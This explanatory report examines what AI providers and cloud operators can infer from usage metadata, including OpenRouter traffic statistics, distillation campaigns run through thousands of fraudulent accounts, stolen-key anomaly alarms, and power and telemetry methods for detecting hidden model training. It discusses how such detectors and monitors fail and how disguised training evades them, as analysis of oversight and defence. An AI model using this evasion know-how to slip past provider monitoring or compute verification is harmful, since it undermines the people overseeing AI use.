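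Customer A's short answers and high cache share are consistent with conversation. The provider could try to confirm this by using request lengths to link requests into conversations, but the method would probably fail at this volume. If each user takes 100 seconds to reply, about 17 other requests arrive in the meantime, and the rule that Nixon and colleagues used checks only the previous ten. Checking further back would turn up more requests from other users that match by chance. The provider could avoid this problem if the customer uses identifiers that link each response to the next request.

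Even with the conversations linked, labeling the application "support" would be a guess, because a tutor, a companion or a staff help desk could have the same figures. The records in *The Storage View Of KV Cache* suggest that company document search can also look like chat. A service that retrieves passages and answers from them averaged 1.9 requests per session and 3,600 input tokens, while Alibaba's open-ended chatbot averaged 1.9 requests per session and 2,300 input tokens.

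The table isn't enough to tell customers D and E apart, because the small differences between them are well within what one customer might show from week to week. Both have about 1,200 uncached input tokens, but comparing input and output lengths across individual requests might help. A translation gets longer as its source does, whereas a generator asked for "a realistic customer complaint" writes about the same amount whatever example it receives. If customer E instead makes its data by paraphrasing real documents, its outputs will also get longer with its inputs, and this comparison won't distinguish the two.

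### The same figures in medicine and law

Two more invented customers extract details from documents. One extracts diagnoses, drugs and dates from clinic letters, and the other extracts landlords, rents and dates from leases. Both send 400 requests an hour on weekdays and 40 an hour at weekends. Each customer's requests open with a fixed 1,500 tokens of instructions, followed by a document of about 2,000 tokens, and the answer is a list of about 220 tokens. Both customers have a cache-hit share of 43%.

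A provider could be fairly confident that each customer is extracting short facts from documents, though writing short summaries would produce similar token counts. The five columns don't show which customer handles medical records. Having these figures for every request, instead of only the medians, would help only if the two kinds of document differ in length or arrive at different times.

Real clinic letters and leases may well differ in this way. A classifier could then learn that shorter documents are usually medical, and it would be wrong about hospital records that run to hundreds of pages and about one-page legal notices. Its error rate would depend on which customers a provider has, and nobody has published that measurement. The output schemas would separate these two customers much more easily, since the schema for clinic letters needs a diagnosis field and the schema for leases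 needs a landlord field.

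## Names, output schemas and account details

A provider may class several fields as metadata even though they contain words. One is the output schema, which would distinguish the clinic letters from the leases.

An output schema is a template for the model's answer. A developer who wants to load answers into a database, for instance, lists the fields that each answer must contain and the type of value each field can hold. This invented and simplified schema might come from a company that sells billing software to clinics:

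```
name: claim_draft
fields:
  patient_member_id   text
  diagnosis_codes     list of text
  procedure_code      text
  insurer             text
  amount_billed       number
  denial_reason       not_covered | no_authorisation | duplicate
```

Anyone can tell from the names in this customer's output schema, without seeing a prompt, that the customer handles insurance claims for medical treatment. If the customer renamed everything "a", "b" and "c", the schema would describe only three pieces of text, a list, a number and a choice of three options, and a hotel could use the same schema for its bookings.

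### What OpenAI does with a schema

OpenAI enforces a schema by converting it into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. After each token, its software blocks any that the rules don't allow. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), preparing the grammar typically took under ten seconds when the feature came out, and up to a minute for a complex schema, so OpenAI stored the result for later requests.

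In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that schemas were not eligible for zero data retention. Its current position is less clear. The data-controls page lists schemas as system data, meaning data without customer content, and leaves them out of the features that support regional storage, but it doesn't repeat the 2024 exclusion. OpenAI's August 2026 promise covers prompts and responses, and a schema is arguably neither. Customers can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI deletes their schemas, and nothing in the documents suggests that OpenAI studies schemas to find out what customers are building.

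Schemas can also hold whole sentences. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer explains that they use the schema to describe each field they want the model to complete. Another developer might put the same descriptions in the prompt, where they would count as content.

A customer can try to hide its purpose by using meaningless field names and explaining them in the prompt. This may make the answers worse, because the model uses the names too. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends clear, intuitive names and descriptions for important fields, and most honest customers have good reason to follow that advice.

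### Tools, projects, files and users

Tool definitions are much the same kind of text. A developer gives each tool a name, a description and a list of inputs that guide when and how the model calls it. One of OpenAI's examples includes a table called "orders" with columns for shipping, delivery and cancellation dates, which is enough to tell that the application is for a shop. If the developer turns on strict checking, OpenAI enforces the tool definition as a schema, so the 2024 exclusion presumably covered it too.

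Engineers don't agree on whether such text is content. The OpenTelemetry standard leaves both tool definitions and messages out of the log by default. Grafana, which sells monitoring software to developers, stores tool definitions and agent names alongside prompts, according to its *Data handling and privacy*.

OpenAI's published rules for several other labels vary:

| Label | Invented example | OpenAI's treatment |
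|---|---|---|
| Project name | claims-appeals | No explicit rule on the data-controls page |
| File name | denied_claims_march.csv | No explicit rule on the data-controls page |
| Identifier of an end user | scrambled login | OpenAI recommends hashing it |
| Profile of a customer's employee | name and work email | System data |

The hashed identifiers are useful mainly for counting. For example, an account with 40 users is more likely to be for an office tool than a consumer app. The other labels in the table are useful only if someone reads them.

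### Telephone numbers and a directory

The best evidence on what knowing people's identities adds to a log comes from telephone records. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency collected phone records in bulk. Officials defended the programme by saying it collected only metadata. In *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much such records reveal.

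*The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016) describes a study in which 823 volunteers installed an Android app that copied their logs of 251,788 calls and 1,234,231 texts. Each entry had the time, direction, length and phone numbers, but no names, recordings or message text.

The researchers picked 30,000 of the numbers at random and looked for them on Facebook, Yelp and Google Places. They matched 32% to a person or business. With a public-records service that cost $19.95 and 70 minutes of Google searches, they identified 82%. (The second figure presumably comes from a much smaller sample, because 70 minutes isn't long enough to search for thousands of numbers.)

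A single call could be revealing once the researchers knew who was on the other end. In *MetaPhone*, a preliminary report on 546 volunteers, Mutchler (2014) found that 57% had at least one call with a health service and 40% with a financial service. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists and made short calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the gun ownership from public sources. They chose not to contact three others, whose calls suggested things like multiple sclerosis and growing cannabis, so those guesses remain unconfirmed.

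The researchers picked out the striking cases, so it is hard to say how often guesses like these are right. They did check their guesses about religion for 15 volunteers who had called a religious organisation and stated their religion on Facebook. They assumed that each volunteer belonged to the religion whose organisations they called most, and were right for 11 of them. With so few people, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, and always guessing the most common religion might have done as well. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers describing their data as "small and unrepresentative".

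One of their results didn't depend on a directory in the same way. They could identify a volunteer's romantic partner with 80% accuracy from the number of calls and 76% from the number of texts. Couples communicate a lot, so counts are enough, much as the timing of requests can be enough to recognise a batch job. But they couldn't have inferred the heart condition without the names of the cardiologists and the hotline, because one long call and several short ones could just as well come from someone arranging for a plumber.

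An AI usage record usually has no equivalent of the number called in a phone record, because every request goes to the provider. For most requests, the customer is therefore the only party to look up. The closest equivalent is the address of an outside server that an agent uses. OpenAI offers a tool that connects its models to other companies' servers, and the address of an insurer's claims system would be as revealing as the number of the heart-monitor hotline.

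### What a provider learns at sign-up

A provider has each customer's billing name and often a work email address. The email domain leads to the company's website, which usually explains what the company sells.

Customers who want more privacy may have to tell the provider more about themselves. OpenAI grants zero data retention only to customers it has approved, and directs interested customers to its sales team, which probably learns what they plan to build. OpenAI also has a healthcare addendum for customers that handle protected health information. Signing it strongly suggests that the customer works in medicine, even if OpenAI keeps none of the customer's prompts.

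Once account details point to a customer's field, traffic adds little about it. Suppose that 4% of customers work in medicine and that a pattern of request lengths is twice as common among them as among other customers. Seeing the pattern raises the chance that a customer is medical from 4% to about 8%. If a website mentioning patients is 100 times as common among medical customers, the website alone raises the chance from 4% to 81%. Adding the length pattern raises it to 89%, provided the two clues are independent. These ratios are invented, but in Chen's test on medical chat users, message length was barely better than guessing, which suggests that a real length pattern might be even weaker.

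Traffic reveals more than a customer's name does about the form a product takes and the task it performs. For example, the request log often shows whether a clinic is running a chatbot for patients or sorting letters overnight, which the clinic's website doesn't reveal. The name is also less useful for a university or a bank, which may have hundreds of unrelated projects on one account, and for a reseller, whose customers the provider may not know.

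A provider can also compare the traffic with what the customer said. If a company describes its product as an appointment reminder but sends 85,000-token requests in long chains, something has changed or the description was wrong. But traffic that fits the description is only weak evidence that the description is true, as with the translation firm that was a front for blackmailers.

### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

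OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hundreds of models from different providers, has all these kinds of information. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used its records to study more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, mostly from the 13 months to November 2025. OpenRouter doesn't appear to have published a newer edition.

The researchers had no access to prompts or answers. Their records covered billions of requests and included the time, model, provider, token counts and delay, whether the customer had streamed or cancelled the answer, and whether the model had called a tool. They still reported what people used the models for, because OpenRouter had software read a sample of the text. Their main findings therefore depend on quite different information:

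| Finding | Information behind it |
|---|---|
| The average prompt grew from about 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens, and the average answer from about 150 to 400 | Token counts |
| A growing share of tokens came from requests in which the model called a tool | Reason the model stopped |
| Reasoning models came to handle more than half of all tokens | Model name |
| Asia's share of spending rose from about 13% to 31% | Billing location |
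| Programming rose from about 11% of tokens to more than 50% | Categories assigned by reading prompts |
| Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens of open-weight models | Categories assigned by reading prompts |
| English accounted for 83% of tokens | Language detected in prompts |

Aubakirova and colleagues located customers by billing address because the locations in the request data were imprecise or anonymised. A billing address may not show where the model is used because, as they acknowledge, a multinational company might pay for every office from one country.

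OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts through Google's text classifier to identify the task, much as Zhang, Huang and colleagues did with their marketplace requests. OpenRouter discarded labels with confidence below 0.5, and the researchers then combined the rest into broad categories such as programming, roleplay and translation. These categories are rough, since "translation", for example, comes from Google's label for language resources, which also covers looking up a foreign word.

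Aubakirova and colleagues call the resulting categories "effectively metadata", but like a safety classifier's verdict, they depend on reading the prompt.

The growth in prompt length shows what reading the sample added. From token counts alone, the researchers could have seen that prompts had quadrupled in length, but they would have had to guess whether customers were sending more code, longer contracts or longer conversations. The categories showed that programming requests, which often exceeded 20,000 tokens, were driving the growth, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short. OpenRouter could then treat a very long prompt in the other 99.75% of traffic as a sign of programming, although it would sometimes be wrong.

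OpenRouter has given two different descriptions of whose prompts it reads. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, the sample came only from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. But OpenRouter states in its privacy documentation that it also categorises some prompts from customers who haven't opted in, and stores those categories without any link to the account. Either way, the categories weren't linked to individual customers, so the researchers couldn't test whether a customer's token counts predicted its task.

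### What applications declare about themselves

OpenRouter can also get labels without reading any prompts, because developers can attach a web address, a title and categories to each request. OpenRouter's *App attribution* lists 15 accepted categories, including "roleplay", "image-gen", "legal" and "cli-agent" (for coding assistants that run in a terminal). Nearly all describe an app's form or task. Only "legal" names a profession, and no category covers medicine or finance.

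The declarations are voluntary, and OpenRouter does not describe any check on whether they are true. Developers have a reason to identify themselves, because OpenRouter publishes rankings of the most-used applications. They can keep a new application off the public pages, but OpenRouter still receives its address and title.

Simon Willison, a programmer, attached this information to a plugin that connects his command-line tool, LLM, to OpenRouter. He could then see charts of the plugin's total usage. In the summer of 2025, the charts showed 480 million tokens through one small Qwen model, apparently because someone had started using it heavily. Willison's label identified the software but not what that person was doing with it. The same is true of labels for any general-purpose tool, including the coding assistants that generate so much of the traffic.

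OpenRouter has both token counts and declared categories for the same applications. It could hide some applications' categories, predict them from the token counts, and check how often the predictions were right, without reading any more prompts. It doesn't appear to have published such a test.

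## Model copying and stolen credentials: misuse visible in account patterns

OpenRouter's labels depend on developers describing their own applications, and someone breaking a provider's rules has little reason to describe theirs accurately. Some misuse still shows up in the account records. A company that copies a model through thousands of false accounts must send many requests, and a thief with a stolen API key rarely uses it the way its owner does.

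### Distillation and the traffic it produces

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. For each answer, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(teacher's next token | question, answer so far)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss is smallest when the student would have written the same answer. This needs only the teacher's text, so an ordinary API account is enough.

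Distillation is common and usually legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and Google Cloud sells tools for it, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Anthropic and Google both object to distillation of their models without permission. Token counts can't show whether a customer has permission, because that depends on who the customer is and what terms they accepted.

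A distiller's traffic depends on how much training data the developer wants, rather than on how many people are using a product, as a chatbot's does. If the student model needs 500,000 worked answers, the developer must send about 500,000 requests, which can run at any hour because nobody has to read the replies as they arrive. Customer E, the invented synthetic-data generator whose figures closely resembled a translation service's, could have been distilling a model, and the shape of its requests would not have revealed it.

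Distillation traffic doesn't follow a single pattern. Anthropic also caught DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, using Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which probably means long inputs and short outputs. Other operators sent Claude their own customers' requests or replayed real conversations, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That traffic could easily have the same input and output lengths and daily rhythm as an ordinary chatbot's, because it began as ordinary chatbot traffic.

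### How large the campaigns were

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so by its account the three broke both its regional rules and its terms on distillation.

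Anthropic's later accusations involved more traffic. In a June letter to two US senators, it accused people linked to Alibaba of running about 25,000 fake accounts, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 (*數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributing 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

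| Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | not stated | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | between May and July 2026 | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | up to about 860 |

The figures in the last column are surprisingly low. Over the 45 days covered by the June letter, the average account made about 26 exchanges a day. The developers whose logs Zhu and colleagues collected averaged 83 requests per session with a coding agent. Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account made only about as many exchanges as ten such sessions, which a keen programmer running several agents could match. A provider that checked accounts individually and flagged only the very busy ones could have missed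 most of this activity.

Averages hide differences between accounts. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic describes as hundreds of accounts, so its accounts averaged at least 3,400 each. MiniMax sent over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek only a little over 150,000, so an alarm triggered only by campaigns of MiniMax's size would have missed DeepSeek. The invented translation firm, with its 4,000 letters a night, would send 150,000 requests in about eight weeks.

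The two sets of Alibaba figures also suggest how incomplete such counts can be. If both are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were missing from the June count. Either the operators sent over 2 million a day from 6 June to the end of July, more than three times the earlier rate, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

### What Anthropic could have learned without reading prompts

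Anthropic's February account includes evidence from billing records, request logs, prompts and public web pages. It doesn't separate them, but most of the findings can be sorted by what an investigator would need to see:

| Finding | Accused | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in step | DeepSeek | Billing records and request times |
| Request metadata led to particular researchers | DeepSeek | Metadata (fields not stated) |
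| Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles | Moonshot | Metadata and public web pages |
| Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | MiniMax | Model names and request times |
| Timing fitted the company's published product plans | MiniMax | Request times and a public document |
| Prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer | DeepSeek | Prompts |
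| Prompts asked for censorship-safe versions of political questions | DeepSeek | Prompts |
| Work concentrated on coding and the use of tools | Moonshot, MiniMax | Prompts, or partly the record of tool calls |

The metadata mostly shows who was responsible. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It doesn't define "request metadata". If the term includes names or email addresses, the match with Moonshot's staff was closer to a directory lookup than to traffic analysis.

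The evidence that these customers were *distilling* comes largely from their prompts. Thousands of accounts that share a few payment cards are suspicious, but they could belong to someone reselling cheap access to students. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Companies cite cases like this when they argue for analysing content across requests.

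Distillation is much more likely if the customer is a rival AI company, but that doesn't show what each request was for. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development, according to a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. Some of a lab's coding requests may therefore be for building its own software.

Anthropic doesn't report whether it first noticed the campaigns through account patterns or through prompts. It has built detectors for both, including one for prompts that try to draw out Claude's reasoning and others for coordinated activity across accounts. Without knowing which came first, we can't tell whether a provider that never read prompts would have found the campaigns itself or could only have traced them after someone else found them.

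### OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI made a similar accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been getting around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the same memo. Neither report gives the number of accounts or exchanges, or explains how OpenAI connected the accounts to the employees. The accusation depends mostly on that connection, because ordinary API customers also use programs to collect outputs.

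Google's threat-intelligence group describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's own language. The analysts used the content of the prompts, specifically the breadth of the questions and an instruction, to infer that the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. They don't name a culprit or say how many accounts were involved. They say Google's systems recognised the attack in real time, but not what data those systems used. The volume alone would hardly have stood out, since the translation firm would reach 100,000 requests in five weeks.

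The US agencies' September advisory is more useful on metadata. It recommends that AI companies watch for three things besides malicious prompts:

- heavy use compared with what the subscription costs
- new accounts that go straight to maximum use
- individual accounts with as much traffic as a large company

A provider can compute all three from billing records and token counts. For example (with invented figures), if most subscribers on a $200 plan use $100 worth of tokens a month and one uses $6,000 worth, several people or a program may be using that account. The heavy user could also be one programmer who leaves agents running overnight.

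The advisory accuses six companies, including all three from Anthropic's February account, so it supports the general picture. But its details aren't entirely reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was released until later in 2025.

### Why coordinated accounts stand out as a group

Coordination is easier to detect in a large group than in any two of its members. Suppose that a provider suspects 200 accounts, and that the hourly requests from each vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 10. If every pair of accounts has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the group's total is

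10 × √(200 + 200 × 199 × ρ)

If the accounts are independent, the correlation ρ between any two of them is 0, and the total varies by about 141. If ρ is 0.05, the total varies by about 468, more than three times as much. In a month of hourly data, a correlation of 0.05 between two accounts would be indistinguishable from chance, but its effect on the total would be obvious.

The provider first has to account for innocent causes of correlation between accounts. Most office workers start at about nine, everyone's requests stop during an outage, and many customers try a new model on the day it comes out. For that last reason, MiniMax's switch to the new Claude model would mean little if it appeared in a single account.

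Finding the 200 accounts is harder than testing whether they act together. 100,000 customers form about 5 billion pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence between two customers would still occur about 5,000 times. An investigator would do better to start from accounts that share a payment card or an internet address, then check whether their traffic rises and falls at the same times. Anthropic cites both shared payment methods and timing in its description of DeepSeek's activity.

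### A stolen key and the account's own history

An API key works for anyone who has it, so if a developer accidentally publishes one, a stranger can send requests that the provider will bill to the developer. ClawBeat lists illegally obtained API keys, fraudulent accounts and stolen credit cards among the ways of gaining access to Claude that Anthropic reported in September. It doesn't specify how many keys were involved, what their owners lost or how anyone noticed.

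An invented theft from the translation firm shows what a provider could look for:

| | Usual weekday | The Sunday of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 22:00 to midnight | 03:00 to 09:00 |
| Requests | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Model | mid-priced | the most expensive |
| Cached input tokens per request | 2,000 | 0 |
| Source of requests | the firm's server | an unfamiliar network abroad |
| Cost | $40 | $3,000 |

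The simplest test compares the day's volume with the account's own average:

z = (today's requests − usual requests) / usual standard deviation

If the firm's nightly count has a standard deviation of 300, Sunday's count is (30,000 − 4,000) / 300, or about 87, standard deviations above the mean. Customers' volumes rarely follow a bell curve, so a provider shouldn't convert that into a probability, but the increase is plainly too large to be an ordinary busy night.

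A smaller theft could go unnoticed in the request volume, since an extra 500 requests on a Tuesday would score only 1.7. The cached-token counts would still reveal it, because the thief's requests wouldn't open with the firm's instructions. If the firm rewrote its instructions, the new version would soon be cached too, so a run of requests with no cached tokens would still be unusual.

The provider can do this with a few weeks of the firm's own records, which it already has, without knowing that the firm translates medical letters. To infer a new customer's purpose, it would need records from many other customers whose purposes it knew, and the new customer would have to resemble them. Requests of 85,000 tokens are normal for a coding agent but very unusual for this firm. A detector that compares the firm with its own past can therefore flag them, whereas one that compares customers with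 one another has to allow for them.

Comparing an account with its own history works best for customers whose habits are steady. Xiang and colleagues found that Alibaba's largest clients were steadier in token length than in request rate, so a change in token length may be a better warning than a change in request rate. The false accounts in distillation campaigns are often too new to have a history, and the provider can only compare them with other new accounts.

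The provider can also ask the owner of a key whether the requests are theirs. If it checks 100,000 accounts a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will send about 100 unnecessary emails a day. If only one theft occurs a day, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. Most owners would still rather answer an email than pay a $3,000 bill, and the provider can use their replies to measure how often its alarms are correct. A suspected distiller's reply would be much less useful, because honest and dishonest customers would both deny distilling the model.

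The alarm shows only that the account's usage has changed. The thief might be running a companion chatbot, generating spam or distilling the model, and the provider would again have to guess which from token counts.

### Innocent causes and unpublished error rates

Legitimate customers produce most of these patterns too:

| Pattern | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of similar prompts, all asking for reasoning | A research group testing a model on a fixed set of exam questions |
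| Sudden use of a new model | The same group, on the day of the model's release |
| New account at maximum use | A company moving an established product from another provider |
| Tenfold rise in a week | A product launch or a mention in the news |
| One payment method, many users and countries | A reseller |
| Many accounts behind one internet address | A university |
| Requests from a new country at new hours | A new office, or a move to a different cloud region |

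Reseller accounts are a particular problem because they can carry distillation and unrelated traffic at once. Anthropic found one unauthorised network that ran more than 20,000 accounts simultaneously and also served customers not involved in distillation. Counting every exchange on such accounts as copying would overstate the size of the campaign, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic.

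Whether a customer is allowed also depends on the provider. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by 台灣產經新聞網. Anthropic would refuse those subsidiaries, so a Singapore billing address and a Chinese parent company would point to a breach of Anthropic's rules but not of OpenAI's.

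No provider appears to have published a false-positive rate for detecting distillation or stolen keys from account patterns. The case studies can't supply one because they describe customers the provider had already judged guilty. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, not as typical misuse, so they don't give a base rate either.

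*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate for an Anthropic method that reads conversations, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation straight after responding. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. They are also rates per conversation, so they don't show what share of innocent *customers* an account-level detector would flag. Since June 2026 the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. Those methods probably included the detectors for coordinated accounts, in which case volume and coordination weren't enough to expose the misuse.

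In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. That could be a great success, but it doesn't show how accurately the measures identify distillers. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, and the data could fall this much whether the measures affected few or many honest customers. Offenders also adapt to whatever a provider looks for, so a detector's error rate on past campaigns may not hold for new ones.

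The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and Google says it has defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. A research group wrongly suspected of distillation might then publish test results based on altered answers. The owner of a stolen key would get an email asking whether the traffic was theirs, but the research group would not, and the provider might never learn of its mistake.

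## Cloud operators: classifying workloads on machines they rent out

A customer can also avoid model providers. If the translation firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, nobody else counts its tokens or logs its requests. The cloud operator that owns the machines normally sees only their load, memory, power and network traffic. It sees the same things when customers train their own models.

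Researchers have become quite good at using these signals to tell whether a machine is training a model or serving one (running it to answer requests). They have done very little testing of whether the signals can also reveal what the model is for.

### How training and serving differ

Serving a model needs only a forward pass, which runs text through the model to produce the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's weights (the numbers it learns) contributed to its errors, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone. The operator can't use this ratio directly because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed.

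The rhythm of the work is more useful for distinguishing training from answering requests. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) calculate at the same time, stop to exchange results, and start again. Power falls during each exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models these exchanges as happening about once a second, with power dropping by roughly 30% of its peak. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset), the cycle takes about 1.4 to 3.3 seconds and the drop is around 80%. A server that answers requests has no such cycle, because requests join and leave the batch being processed at every step.

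Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, list several other differences, which the table combines with the power patterns:

| Signal | Large training run | Fine-tuning | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | up to tens of thousands | usually far fewer | depends on demand |
| Chip use | nearly constant | probably similar, for less time | varies with requests |
| Power | regular dips | slower, deeper dips | irregular |
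| Traffic between machines | heavy, in fixed patterns | heavy only if the job spans machines | usually lighter |
| Traffic to the internet | little during the run | little during the run | requests and answers |

Memory use is a less reliable clue to whether a customer is training or serving a model. Training takes more memory because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each weight. A model with 7 billion weights commonly takes about 112 gigabytes to train and about 14 gigabytes to serve at two bytes per weight. But serving software often fills the spare memory with stored calculations for its users' conversations, so both kinds of job can use most of a chip's memory.

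### What operators already record

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of others. They found that operators already collect data on billing, power use and network traffic between machines, and some also record how busy each chip is. They judged it "likely feasible" to use these data to recognise large training and serving jobs, but didn't think an operator could verify the training data or the code without looking at them.

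Operators can also work out how much computation a customer could have done:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

Suppose the translation firm rents eight chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together the chips can perform at most about 2 × 10²² operations in that time. A US executive order that was in force until January 2025 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about 5,000 times as many. The bill alone therefore shows that the firm didn't do such a run on those machines, although it could have rented others elsewhere. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) looks for a similar upper limit using measured power, for cases where nobody trusts the operator's records.

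### The MIT Supercloud challenge

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, asked whether a minute of hardware readings is enough to identify the model a job is training. They ran 3,430 training jobs on an MIT cluster and labelled each with one of 26 architectures (how a model's parts connect). The readings, from seven GPU sensors, covered chip use, memory, temperature and power.

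Their best classifier, a random forest, was right 93.0% of the time on data from the middle minute of each job, compared with about 4% for random guessing. It used 28 numbers describing how much each reading varied and how each pair of readings moved together. The best result for the first minute was 83.2%, probably because many jobs begin the same way, by loading data. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised whole jobs instead of single minutes and raised accuracy above 95%.

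Both scores may be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, and each GPU produced its own recording, so the second experiment had 19,481 recordings from the same 3,430 jobs. The researchers apparently split these into training and test sets at random, without keeping each job's recordings together. GPUs working on the same job tend to behave alike, so the classifier may often have been tested on near copies of recordings it was trained on.

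Knowing which of the 26 classes a model belongs to also reveals little about what it is used for. Nine were versions of U-Net, a design that marks out regions of an image, such as tumours in a scan or roads in a satellite photograph. SchNet and DimeNet are exceptions. They were designed to predict the properties of molecules, so recognising either would point to chemistry. But they accounted for only 72 of the jobs, so the classifier's overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it recognised them. Architecture is even less informative for language models, since a translator, a coding assistant and a companion chatbot can all use the same architecture.

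### Tests for regulators and treaties

In 2026, several researchers tested whether an inspector could detect training, in case governments agree to limit it. Some apparently simple clues are poor ones. People sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers than serving, for example, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models at low precision. The newer tests use power and other physical readings:

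- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one GPU. They told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, on language models absent from the classifier's training data.
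- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, monitored one GPU for training hidden among permitted work, and detected all 188 episodes.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham used a simulated power meter for a whole facility. They detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari's test is the closest to a cloud operator's situation, since the operator can often read the built-in counters. Its false positive rate was 3.06%, and about half of the recordings in the test were of training. If only 1 in 20 recordings from an operator's machines were of training, the precision formula from the first section gives a precision of 63%. That is enough to plan capacity but not to accuse a customer. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest cases of deliberately disguised training.

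An inspector who suspects the operator can't rely on built-in counters, because the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore used an outside probe. Their classifier depended heavily on the brief dip in power that each optimiser update produces, and they made sure that every five-second training recording contained at least one update. A larger model might go longer than five seconds between updates, so a recording of that length could miss the dip.

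Like the stolen-key alarm in the previous section, Kimpson's monitor learns what the permitted work looks like on a particular GPU and flags anything different. It detected hidden training after a median of three seconds and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The monitor also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, an idle GPU set off the alarm 99.97% of the time.

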